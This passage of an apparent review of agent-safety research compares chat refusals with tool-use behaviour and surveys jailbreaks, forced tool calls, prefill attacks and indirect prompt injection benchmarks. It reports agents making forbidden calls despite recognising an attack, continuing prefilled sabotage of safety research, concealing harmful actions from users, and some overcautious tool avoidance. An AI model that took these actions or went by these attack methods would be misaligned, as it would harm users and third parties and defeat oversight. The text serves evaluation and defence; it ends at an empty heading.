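A rough keyword classifier suggests that Claude recognised the attack in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs and went ahead anyway. In its written reasoning for one run, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak and resolved not to bypass security. It then tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The benchmark's software blocked the calls, but Claude could not have known that it would.

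### What counts as a forbidden action

These figures are hard to translate into real harm. The tools are simulated and return all their data whatever the model asks for, without a login or permission check. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counts as forbidden. The tools' descriptions include a warning that they hold sensitive data, so the rule isn't unreasonable, but opening a file counts as just as serious a failure as sending it to a stranger.

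The rules also flagged 3.8% of the legitimate requests, and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. In one of these, DeepSeek had to check a single configuration setting, but after retrieving it, also requested the complete configuration. This was careless but not an attempt to steal anything.

An agent writes its final reply after its tool calls, so some of the 219 cases may be runs in which the model fetched the data, noticed the problem and withheld the data from the user. That is better than disclosing it, but the agent in the clinic would still have opened a patient's file for someone with no right to it. If the tool had sent an email instead, a refusal in the final reply would come too late to stop it.

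According to the paper, Claude leads mostly because it tends not to use tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude called no tool in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Every model did badly in the runs where it called at least one tool. Depending on the model, only 11% to 24% of those runs had no forbidden call.

This caution seems excessive. A model that refuses a harmful request usually calls no tool, so excluding runs without tool calls removes most of the successful refusals. Distinguishing refusal from a general reluctance to use tools would require knowing how readily Claude used the same tools for legitimate work.

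DeepSeek's odd result does look like reluctance. The prompt encouraging tool use more than doubled the model's share of safe runs but also cut its average number of calls from 3.4 to 1.8, and the researchers could not explain why.

A more basic limitation is that the models in the benchmark always had tools, so the results don't show whether the same model would have refused the same request in chat. They do show that an agent's actions can contradict what it says within a run.

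### The same request with and without tools

Researchers had already seen a browser agent pursue requests that its underlying model refused in chat. To compare chat and tool use systematically, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law for *Behavior Beyond Text*, half of them harmful. The prompts are grouped in matched triples, which give a model essentially the same request in three forms: in plain chat, with tools and ordinary wording, and with tools and more pressure to comply.

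The team tested five models with public weights and used twenty rules to flag unsafe tool calls, such as requests for protected health data or calls missing a required approval.

Their main measure is conditioned divergence. Let R be the set of harmful triples in which the model refused the chat version. Then

conditioned divergence = (number of triples in R with an unsafe call when tools are available) / (number of triples in R)

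The denominator contains only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model can't get a bad score simply by refusing rarely.

Qwen3-14B was tested on 384 harmful triples and refused the chat version of 289 (75.3%). With tools and ordinary wording, it made an unsafe call in 150 of those 289 cases, a conditioned divergence of 52%. This was the highest of the five models, and the lowest was 10%.

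That number is hard to interpret without a baseline. If chat refusals carried over to some extent, a model should make unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on those it hadn't. The published rates let us check this. Qwen made an unsafe call in 209 of the 384 triples, so 59 of these came from the 95 requests it had not refused, a rate of 62%. The last column below gives this rate for every model.

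| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, after a chat refusal | Unsafe call with tools, after no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 10% | 14% |

Chat refusals predicted safer behaviour in all five models, but only weakly in some. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call after a chat refusal, while Qwen was only slightly less likely to. These differences may overstate how much refusals carry over, since the requests that a model refuses in chat are probably the more blatant ones.

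Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so it seems safer partly because it uses tools less in general.

Pressure in the prompt was not the main cause of the failures. It raised conditioned divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, but made no difference in Llama or Command R and slightly lowered the rate in Gemma.

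A cautious system prompt had a larger effect, as it did in *Mind the GAP*. Switching from a neutral prompt to a cautious one lowered divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama. Even with the cautious prompt, Qwen failed on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

The comparison's biggest weakness is that the prompts changed along with the tools. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the others tell the model to use particular ones. The wording of an order to run a named function might make a model less likely to refuse, whether or not it can run the function. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having tools.

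*Mind the GAP* provides some indirect evidence, because half of its prompts described only the user's goal. Naming the tools made a significant difference for just one of its six models, GPT-5.2, by about 10 points. Naming tools therefore probably explains some of the divergence, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

Chance could also explain some of the difference between chat and tool runs. The measure compares one chat answer with one tool run, and a model that refuses a request once may comply when someone repeats it, as Nguyen and colleagues found with Llama 2. Two chat runs of the same request might therefore also give different results.

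The software also never executed the calls, so the study counts attempts rather than consequences. All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind those a hospital or bank would now be likely to choose for a sensitive job.

### A weaker refusal signal inside the model

Public weights allowed Gupta and colleagues to look for a cause inside the models. As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, which its successive layers read and update. The team recorded this list at the point where the model was about to answer a chat prompt. They averaged the lists over harmful prompts and over benign ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

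r = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖

Here μ is an average list, and the division only scales the result, r, to a standard length. This makes r a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states. The refusal activation for any new prompt is a single number that measures how far the model's state extends along r. The researchers call r the refusal direction because Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing such a direction made chat models stop refusing and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

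In four of the five models, the refusal activation on harmful requests was lower with tools than in chat. The fifth, Llama, had no detectable change. In all five, a lower activation predicted an unsafe call. A random run with an unsafe call had a lower activation than a random run without one 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, the team restored it by resetting the activation in each tool run to its value on the matching chat prompt. This prevented 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. It prevented 90% in Gemma, though Gemma had made unsafe calls on only 13% of the 300 prompts before the reset.

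Most of the prevented calls disappeared because the model stopped calling tools altogether. When a model still made a call after the change, the call was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The direction seems to have much more effect on whether a model calls tools than on which calls it makes.

That makes it an imprecise control. The team also strengthened the signal beyond its natural level. In Mistral and Llama, the setting that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of benign ones. A weaker setting worked better in Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without changing benign tool use.

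Restoring the signal may have prevented so few unsafe calls because refusal also depends on other directions, or on layers and tokens that the team didn't change.

The direction identified in some models may also have been the wrong one. Removing a genuine refusal direction should make a model refuse less in chat, but Qwen's refusals rose from 78% to 94% and Gemma's from 66% to 100%. In Llama, the direction computed from tool prompts differed considerably from the one computed from chat prompts, which may be why its chat signal did not weaken.

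Llama's figures warrant caution because it made unsafe calls on 29% of prompts in the main test and 61% in this one. The signal might well be useful for monitoring, but there is only limited evidence that its weakening causes the failures.

### Refusals that weaken as tool results accumulate

Tools can also affect what a model writes. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models that accept images, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. A typical request pairs a photograph of someone picking a pocket with a question about how to do it. The researchers gave each model the same requests twice, once without tools and once with optional, harmless tools that could zoom in on the image, label objects, read text or run code. A judge model then decided whether each written answer was a refusal.

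The failures in this study are harmful answers, so they aren't direct evidence about harmful tool calls. But the study does test whether ordinary refusals persist in the agent loop, and it uses newer models than the other studies.

Every model refused less often with tools, on all three sets of requests. The non-refusal rate rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It went from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5V-Turbo had the largest rise, from 38.7% to 51.3%.

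To check whether their instructions for tool use had caused the increase, the researchers cut them to a minimum, but the increase persisted. It was even larger in Google's agentic vision mode, a commercial product they didn't build. Gemini 3 Flash failed on 33.1% of requests outside that mode and 48.2% in it.

Takehi and colleagues suggest "context dilution" as one cause. The user states the harmful aim at the start, and each tool result adds more material between that request and the final answer. By the time the model answers, the aim may have less influence than the accumulated observations about the image.

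The test used requests that a model had refused without tools. With tools available, the model hardly ever complied when it made no calls, and it complied more often the more calls it made. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the calls cause compliance, because the model decides how many to make. A model that is going to refuse has little reason to zoom in on anything, while one that is going to help may zoom in several times, so the willingness to help could be causing the calls.

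A second experiment avoids this problem. The team repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, and refusal failures fell by 7.6% on average. This fits the dilution idea, although a reminder might also make a model more careful in plain chat.

Another test used a fake zoom tool that returned the original image unchanged. The failure rate was almost the same with either tool (34.0% and 34.2%), so what the tool returns seems to matter less than whether the model has been using tools.

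*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* found that ordinary earlier work made agents safer. This seems to conflict with dilution, but both findings could be right if what matters is how much material follows the harmful request. In the cold-start study, the request came after the earlier work, shortly before the model responded, whereas Takehi and colleagues put it first and the tool results after it.

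### What laboratories report about newer models

None of these studies covers the models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since June 2026. The main evidence about those models comes from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with each release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of how agents handle sensitive and harmful requests, some made in chats where the model can act through connected services. The test scores the model's actions as well as its final reply, as *Mind the GAP* recommended. OpenAI based the test on difficult conversations from real use and found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising potential harm and avoiding harmful actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives planning a violent attack and committing fraud as example requests.

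Anthropic also tests malicious use of agents separately from harmful requests in chat. Its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that they scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests, a performance Anthropic calls broadly comparable. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. If agent safety were simply a by-product of chat safety, it would be expected to slip too, so separate agent tests are worth having.

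These cards make it less important whether chat refusals carry over to tool calls. A developer that can measure harmful tool calls can also train against them, rather than hope that training on text will be enough. But the cards mostly compare each model with earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra could be safer than its predecessor both in chat and as an agent, and still do things with tools that it would refuse to describe in chat.

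Refusals can also differ between variants of the same model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, describes an early variant that ran without the product's separate biology classifiers and rarely refused requests in one biology test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

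A refusal that a user sees may therefore come from a classifier around the model instead of the model itself. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's card, similarly describes the two as the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. Whether a classifier's refusal carries over depends partly on whether the classifier also checks tool calls. That depends on how the company built the product, so nobody can learn it by studying the model alone.

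### A matched test on current models

A better test would take a current model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and give it identical requests in chat and with tools, without naming any tool. It would repeat each request many times in both settings, which would show how much of the divergence is chance. A useful measure would be

excess divergence = P(harmful action with tools | refused in chat) − P(harmful answer on a second chat attempt | refused in chat)

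A result near zero would mean that tools make refusals only slightly less reliable than they already are. The tools should work inside a closed environment, so that testers can distinguish an agent that opened a patient's file from one that mailed it. Running legitimate tasks with the same tools would show whether the model was refusing harmful work or just avoiding tools. Running every task with and without the product's classifiers would show whether refusals came from the model or the classifiers.

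The best current models probably still have a gap, but a much smaller one than Qwen's. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost only a few points when they used tools to examine images, but those tools could do no damage, and the best evidence on harmful calls comes from older models. A small team outside the laboratories should be able to afford a matched test of a few hundred requests. The model fees for all 17,496 planned runs of *Mind the GAP* came to about $120, though the newest models may cost more.

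## Jailbreaks and forced tool calls in agents

An employee whose agent refuses to fetch a former partner's file may try again with a jailbreak developed for chatbots. Whoever writes the agent's software can instead change the settings to force the model to call a tool. Most public evidence on both methods comes from 2024 and from models that have since been replaced, so the exact rates it reports are out of date. How these methods work is still relevant because some current models accept the same settings.

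### A chat jailbreak on the agents of 2024

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 openly malicious tasks for *AgentHarm*, in eleven categories including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. They expanded these to 440 by varying how much detail and guidance the request gave. Each task needs between two and eight different tools, usually in a particular order. In one, the agent has to find a forger online and order a fake passport by email. The tools are imitations, so the agent's actions have no effect outside the test.

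The harm score measures how much of the malicious task the agent completes, based on a handwritten checklist for each task. Software checks most items, such as whether an email went to the right address, and a judge model handles only narrow points, such as whether the email asks for a passport. A second judge model reads all the agent's messages and decides whether the agent refused. Each task also has a harmless version, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which shows how well the model does similar work when it has no reason to refuse.

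The harm score is useful because some jailbreaks damage a model's abilities. An impaired model may still give a dangerous answer as a chatbot, but as an agent it will probably fail at a task with several steps. An agent also has more chances to start refusing. If it stops halfway through a task, it may never take the harmful step, such as sending an email, whereas a chatbot that starts refusing halfway through an answer may already have given the harmful part.

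The team took one general-purpose jailbreak text written for chatbots, edited it slightly to mention tool calls, and allowed one attempt per task. GPT-4o's harm score rose from 48.4% to 72.7%, and its refusal rate fell from 48.9% to 13.6%. The jailbreak had a larger effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been much more careful without it. Its harm score rose from 13.5% to 68.7%, and its refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 16.7%.

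The same text did not work against some models. Claude 3 Haiku refused slightly more often with the jailbreak than without it, and Llama 3.1 405B still refused 92% of tasks. The harm score rose for eleven of the fifteen models, though for a few it rose by only about a point.

Jailbroken agents kept most of their competence. In the runs where it didn't refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks and 82.0% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%. GPT-4o mini scored about ten points lower on the malicious tasks than on the harmless ones. The tasks were fairly easy, so these results show that basic tool use survives a jailbreak, but not that a jailbroken agent could run a long and complicated fraud.

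More capable models also did more damage when they complied. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly ever refused but scored only 62.7% in its non-refused runs, because it called tools with made-up arguments and in the wrong order. GPT-4o scored 90.1%. The harm per successful jailbreak could therefore rise even as the jailbreak rate falls.

The jailbreak seemed to work better on agents than on chatbots. GPT-4o refused 9.1% of jailbroken requests as an agent, compared with 31.8% of similar requests that needed no tools as a chatbot. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 29.5% and 72.7%. Claude 3 Haiku, however, refused more often as an agent. The comparison used at most 76 tasks, and the team had adapted its jailbreak to agents, which may have made it less effective in chat.

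Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, found an even higher rate in a browser agent running on GPT-4o, which attempted 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people reworded the requests. The agent had already attempted 74 when asked plainly, so rewording added only 24. These counts include attempts that failed. An agent running on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, attempted 63 of the reworded requests. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a smaller effect in programming, where putting a model inside a coding agent multiplied attack success rates by 1.6 on average.

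In *AgentHarm*, a simple instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's refusals of jailbroken tasks from 13.6% to 89.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 16.7% to 67.0%. Mistral Large 2 still refused none. The team used a static jailbreak written before it added the instruction, and warns that a better jailbreak might get around the instruction. The test also left out jailbreaks spread over several turns, because its users never sent a follow-up message.

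### Taking away the place for a refusal

Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, a guide for developers using the Claude 4 generation, describes two kinds of forced tool call, in which a developer requires the model to call either any one of its tools or a particular one.

Developers force tool calls to get data in a fixed format, but also to make sure the model uses a tool. For example, the developer of a weather app may want it to look up the forecast even when the model would otherwise answer without checking.

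Anthropic implemented the setting by starting the model's answer with the opening of a tool call. The model had to continue from there, so even if the user asked, it could not write any text or reasoning before the call, which is where a refusal normally goes.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested forced tool calls as a basic attack on nine models, without any jailbreak text. Refusals fell in seven of them. The other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral Large 2, had refused almost nothing even without forced calls. The table shows the five models that refused at least 40% of tasks when tool calls were not forced.

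| Model | Refusals: free choice → forced | Harm score: free choice → forced | Harm score within refused runs: free choice → forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% → 41% | 48% → 58% | 5% → 17% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 84% → 63% | 11% → 34% | 1% → 12% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76% → 63% | 21% → 43% | 2% → 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85% → 85% | 14% → 30% | 4% → 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% → 80% | 14% → 27% | 0% → 12% |

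The last column doesn't appear in the paper, but it follows from the published figures. If r is the refusal rate, H the overall harm score and N the average score in runs without a refusal, then the average score in the refused runs is

R = (H − (1 − r) × N) / r

Claude 3 Opus's harm score doubled, though its refusal rate barely changed. Almost all of the increase came from runs that the judge still counted as refusals. Most likely, the model made the forced call, which earned some points on the checklist, and then refused once it could write freely again. As in *Mind the GAP*, such a refusal comes too late if the call has already sent an email.

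A model that has to call a tool can pick a harmless one or leave the arguments empty. It can sometimes also write its objection into an argument, or fill the call with harmless content. GPT-4o filled calls with harmless content in some runs, though *AgentHarm* doesn't link these runs to forced calls. When asked to post something encouraging self-harm, it called the right tool but wrote a post discouraging self-harm.

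These options are more limited than an ordinary refusal, and refusal training may have included few examples of them. The model can write an objection in a field that accepts any text, but not in one for a patient number. Developers who need forced calls could add a tool that only declines the task. That would give the model an obvious safe choice, as long as the setting lets it choose among tools.

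### Safety training and the first few tokens

A leading explanation of why the start of an answer matters so much comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained versions of two small models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with the base models from which developers had made them. They gave both versions harmful requests along with harmful answers, and measured at each token how differently the two would continue:

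Dₖ = Σᵥ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

Here P(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to v as the k-th token, Q(v) is the base model's probability, and the sum covers every possible token. Dₖ is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

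In the reverse experiment, the team made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their answers with a short apology and refusal. Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Most of the apparent safety in Llama and Gemma could therefore come from learning how to begin an answer.

Qi and colleagues think ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example answers rarely start one with harmful instructions and then refuse. When a model learns from scores on its own answers, it soon opens with a refusal nearly every time, so it gets little practice at recovering from a harmful start.

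Prefill is text placed at the start of the model's answer, from which the model must continue. Developers use it for harmless purposes such as setting the answer's format. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the beginning of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the prefill got longer.

A forced tool call in Anthropic's implementation was a kind of prefill, so it skipped the tokens where these models had learned to refuse. But the opening of a tool call commits the model only to a format, unlike the first lines of a harmful answer, which commit it to the harm. That may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused 80% of tasks when forced to call a tool. The comparison is also limited because Qi and colleagues studied written answers by small models, not tool calls.

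Forced calls may also reduce refusals by denying models the chance to reason first. In a separate *AgentHarm* test without forced calls or a jailbreak, telling models to reason about their actions before taking them raised refusals from 48.9% to 61.7% for GPT-4o and from 85.2% to 93.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A vaguer instruction to think step by step made little difference. Forced calls removed both this reasoning and the place where models usually refuse, so *AgentHarm* can't show which loss mattered more.

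Training can make refusals depend less on how the response begins. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which improved its resistance to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged training suppressed harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, and made prefill less effective.

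*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models still carry an internal signal of harm well into a harmful answer. The signal becomes clear when software inserts the markers that normally open the model's turn, so a provider could use it to check an answer partway through. These results concern harmful text, and it isn't obvious how well they apply to a tool call made up of a patient number and an email address.

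### What Anthropic reports and restricts

In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prefill. A partial-turn prefill supplies the start of an unfinished answer, as in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. Anthropic calls it the more powerful technique and has not made it generally available to outside users on Claude Opus 4.6 or later models. A full-turn prefill inserts complete earlier messages that the model supposedly wrote.

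Resistance to full-turn prefill has evidently not improved with every Anthropic release. In an Anthropic audit of about 2,900 simulated investigations per model, run without the product's extra classifiers, Mythos 5 was about as susceptible as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more susceptible than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Anthropic later reported that Sonnet 5 was also slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6.

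The same card includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute that is closer to agent work. The institute started models partway through a run, with a prefilled history in which they appeared to have already begun sabotaging AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In the tests without a prefilled history, Mythos 5 never began sabotage.

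The institute warns that models may never encounter such a history in real use. Still, the result suggests that an agent's past actions can affect its next one, somewhat as the start of an answer affects the rest. If so, an agent that has taken one bad step would be a concern even if nobody is attacking it.

Anthropic has also restricted forced tool calls. According to its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5 rejected prefilled answers but accepted forced calls, while Fable 5.1 rejects both with an error message. Developers can instead name the tool in their instructions and let the model decide whether to call it, so that it can again refuse in writing.

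The change may have had little to do with jailbreaks. LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to different companies' models, explains that Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers and that a forced call would skip this step. Anthropic had already ruled out forced calls during extended reasoning in an older guide. Whatever the motive, the restriction blocks this jailbreak method on Fable 5.1.

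The rule against forced tool calls may not cover all of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists reasoning as always on for the newer Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but not for the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so the technical objection to forced calls would be weaker for those two. No provider can enforce such a rule on models with public weights, because whoever runs the model controls all the text it continues from.

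### Who can force a call

The developer, or whoever else controls the request sent to the model, sets the tool-call option. Someone who writes a web page can't set it, because their text reaches the model inside a tool result, while the option is a separate field that the clinic's own software fills in. The same is true of prefill. An employee who uses the agent through its normal screen can't force a call either, unless the clinic has given them access to the settings.

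Adding the effect of forced calls to the success rate of indirect prompt injection would be a mistake. Forcing calls raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score by 13 points on requests from a malicious user, so that number doesn't apply to a stranger who can only plant text. A malicious developer doesn't need a planted page and, besides forcing calls, could delete the safety instructions or switch to a model that refuses less.

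The more common danger is probably accidental. Suppose the clinic's developer forces a tool call so that every answer arrives in a format the billing system can read. This leaves the model less room to refuse a malicious employee's request. If the agent also reads web pages at that step, the forced call could help an attacker who planted an instruction in one of them, even though the attacker had no control over the setting. Only a test of that combination could show whether it helps.

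### Retests on current models

Repeating *AgentHarm* with its old jailbreak would show little. Developers have had two years to train against that text and others like it, so its success rate would probably be low. A fair retest needs adaptive attacks, with a stated limit on the number of attempts. It could use the 30% of tasks kept private, since current models may have seen the public ones in training. It should also report harm scores alongside refusals, because stronger models are likely to accomplish more when an attack succeeds.

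For forced calls, the most informative experiment would take models that still accept the setting and give them the same harmful requests under four conditions:

| | Model may reason first | No reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of tool or text | Normal use | Shows the effect of losing the reasoning |
| Forced tool call | Shows the effect of losing the written refusal | Both losses together |

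Some providers don't allow every combination, but researchers could test all four on a model with public weights. If harmful calls increased only when the model couldn't reason first, letting it reason before a forced call would be enough to fix the problem. If they increased whenever the model had to call a tool, developers would need to train models to decline inside the call or give them a tool for declining. Scorers would have to read the arguments of each call, because a simple count of tool calls would record a call with empty fields or a harmless message as a failure, even though it is safe.

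Models that reject forced calls, such as Fable 5.1, need a different test. Anthropic suggests that developers add a system message saying the application requires a certain call. The model can still refuse, but it has an instruction from a trusted source to skip the text and call the tool. Comparing refusals with and without that message would show how much of the old weakness remains. Some may remain, since wording alone made a large difference to the models in *Mind the GAP*.

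## How often instructions in web pages and files take over an agent

When an honest employee at the clinic asks the agent to compare two insurers, the agent may send a patient's file to whoever wrote one of the pages it read. It is hard to say how often this would happen. Outside tests published in 2026 report attack success rates from 0.5% to 69% overall, and from 3% or less to 53% for GPT-5 alone. Much of that spread comes from how researchers built the tests and what they counted.

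### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In March, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) described the biggest of these tests, a public competition. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

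Gray Swan designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The Arena tested models from all four, so it wasn't completely independent of them. But members of the public wrote the attacks, and the website hid the models' names from them.

In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as email or a shop's order system. In 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began partway through a conversation in which a user had given the agent a legitimate task. The participant filled in one piece of text that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

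In 32 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a judge model scored the message. Seven other scenarios were judged on the action alone, and two on the message alone.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool use, 3.1% on computer use and 2.5% on coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have been harder to attack because they were based on real transcripts, which probably looked more like the models' safety training.

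The participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and one family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. About one in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Over the whole competition, the prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack. This suggests that finding an attack can be inexpensive, though the figure isn't a good estimate of what a criminal would pay, since many participants probably worked for little or nothing.

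However, the Arena made attacks easier than usual. Participants could read the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off any extra filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't test attackers who could respond to the agent over several turns.

### Why concealment matters

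Most people who use an agent read its final message and little else. Many agents also show a record of their tool calls, but it can be long and technical, and few users will check it after getting a good answer.

In one Arena scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. Planted text gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. If the assistant had mentioned what it did, the user could have opened the message.

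Counting an attack as successful only if the agent also conceals the harmful action lowers the measured rate considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the final message, which gives the overall rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 24% of the harmful actions passed that check, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Without the concealment requirement, Gemini's rate would have been about twice as high and Claude's about four times as high, so the ratio between them would have been about half as large.

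Both rates are useful. The clinic can't recall a patient's file once it has left, whether or not the agent discloses sending it. But an employee who learns of the leak can stop the agent, report the page and warn the patient. If nobody notices, the same page may cause another leak the next day.

### What other tests count as a success

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the test suite that CAISI later used, combines 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 cases. Ordinary code checks whether the attacker's goal was met, since text that fooled the agent might also fool an AI judge. The attacks worked in under 25% of cases against the best agents of the time. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often tried to follow the planted instructions but failed to carry them out.

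*WASP*, a 2025 test of browser agents on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit, reported how often agents abandoned the user's task for the attacker's at any point (the intermediate rate) and how often they finished the attacker's task (the end-to-end rate). OpenAI's o1 was the most easily diverted model, at about 86% of runs, but it finished the attacker's task in only about 17%. *WASP* called this "security by incompetence", a protection that disappears as agents improve.

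Even papers that use WASP can therefore define success differently. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) takes the cautious approach of counting a diversion as a successful attack. *ceLLMate* (2025) points out that WASP's static attacks rarely succeed end to end, so a low end-to-end rate is weak evidence that a new defence works.

#### StakeBench

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, built StakeBench around a simulated online shop. An attacker who plants text there can change only what an ordinary reviewer or seller can, such as reviews, ratings and product details. The team tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 3,168 runs, 1,872 used planted text, and the rest put the attack in the user's own request.

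Planted text achieved the attacker's goal in 42% of NanoBrowser runs with GPT-5 and 69% with Gemini. In BrowserUse, the rates for the two models were almost equal, at 53% and 54%, so the choice of model mattered much less there.

StakeBench records whether an attack disrupted the user's own task, but doesn't check whether the agent's message hides the attack. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded about half the time and disrupted the task in fewer than one run in five. Many victims would therefore have received what they asked for and had no obvious reason to be suspicious.

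The success rate also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. When the planted text pushed a product from the category the user was shopping for, it succeeded in 71% of BrowserUse runs and 79% of NanoBrowser runs. For a product from another category, the rates were 31% and 28%. Agents are supposed to take reviews into account, so a push towards a similar product is presumably harder to recognise as an attack. Such a push is also much less serious than a leaked medical file, and StakeBench's high rates don't measure the chance of such a leak.

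Another experiment showed that agents' limited ability still protects some users. One type of attack succeeded against BrowserUse in 97% of runs that started at the planted text, but in 71% of runs that started from the shop's home page, where the agent sometimes failed before reaching the attack.

#### LivePI

For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. They gave it live email and chat accounts that they controlled, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. An attack counted as a success only if the planted content influenced the run and the attacker's goal was achieved. Over 169 cases, the success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

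These totals hide large differences between channels.

| Where the attack was | Cases per model | Lowest rate among five models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Linked code repository or package | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Local file | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Public web post | 50 | 0% | 20% |

The group chat result was at least partly due to how OpenClaw labelled messages. It gave messages from anyone in the group the role "user", while it labelled tool results as tool results. The models therefore had some reason to treat a stranger's message as a request from their own user.

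Group chat accounted for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. In emails, local files and web posts combined, attacks succeeded in 1 of 150 cases against Claude and 31 of 150 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. That gap is much wider than the gap between the two models' totals. But Zhao and colleagues ran each case only once, so the rate of 1 in 150 is a rough estimate.

#### INFUSE

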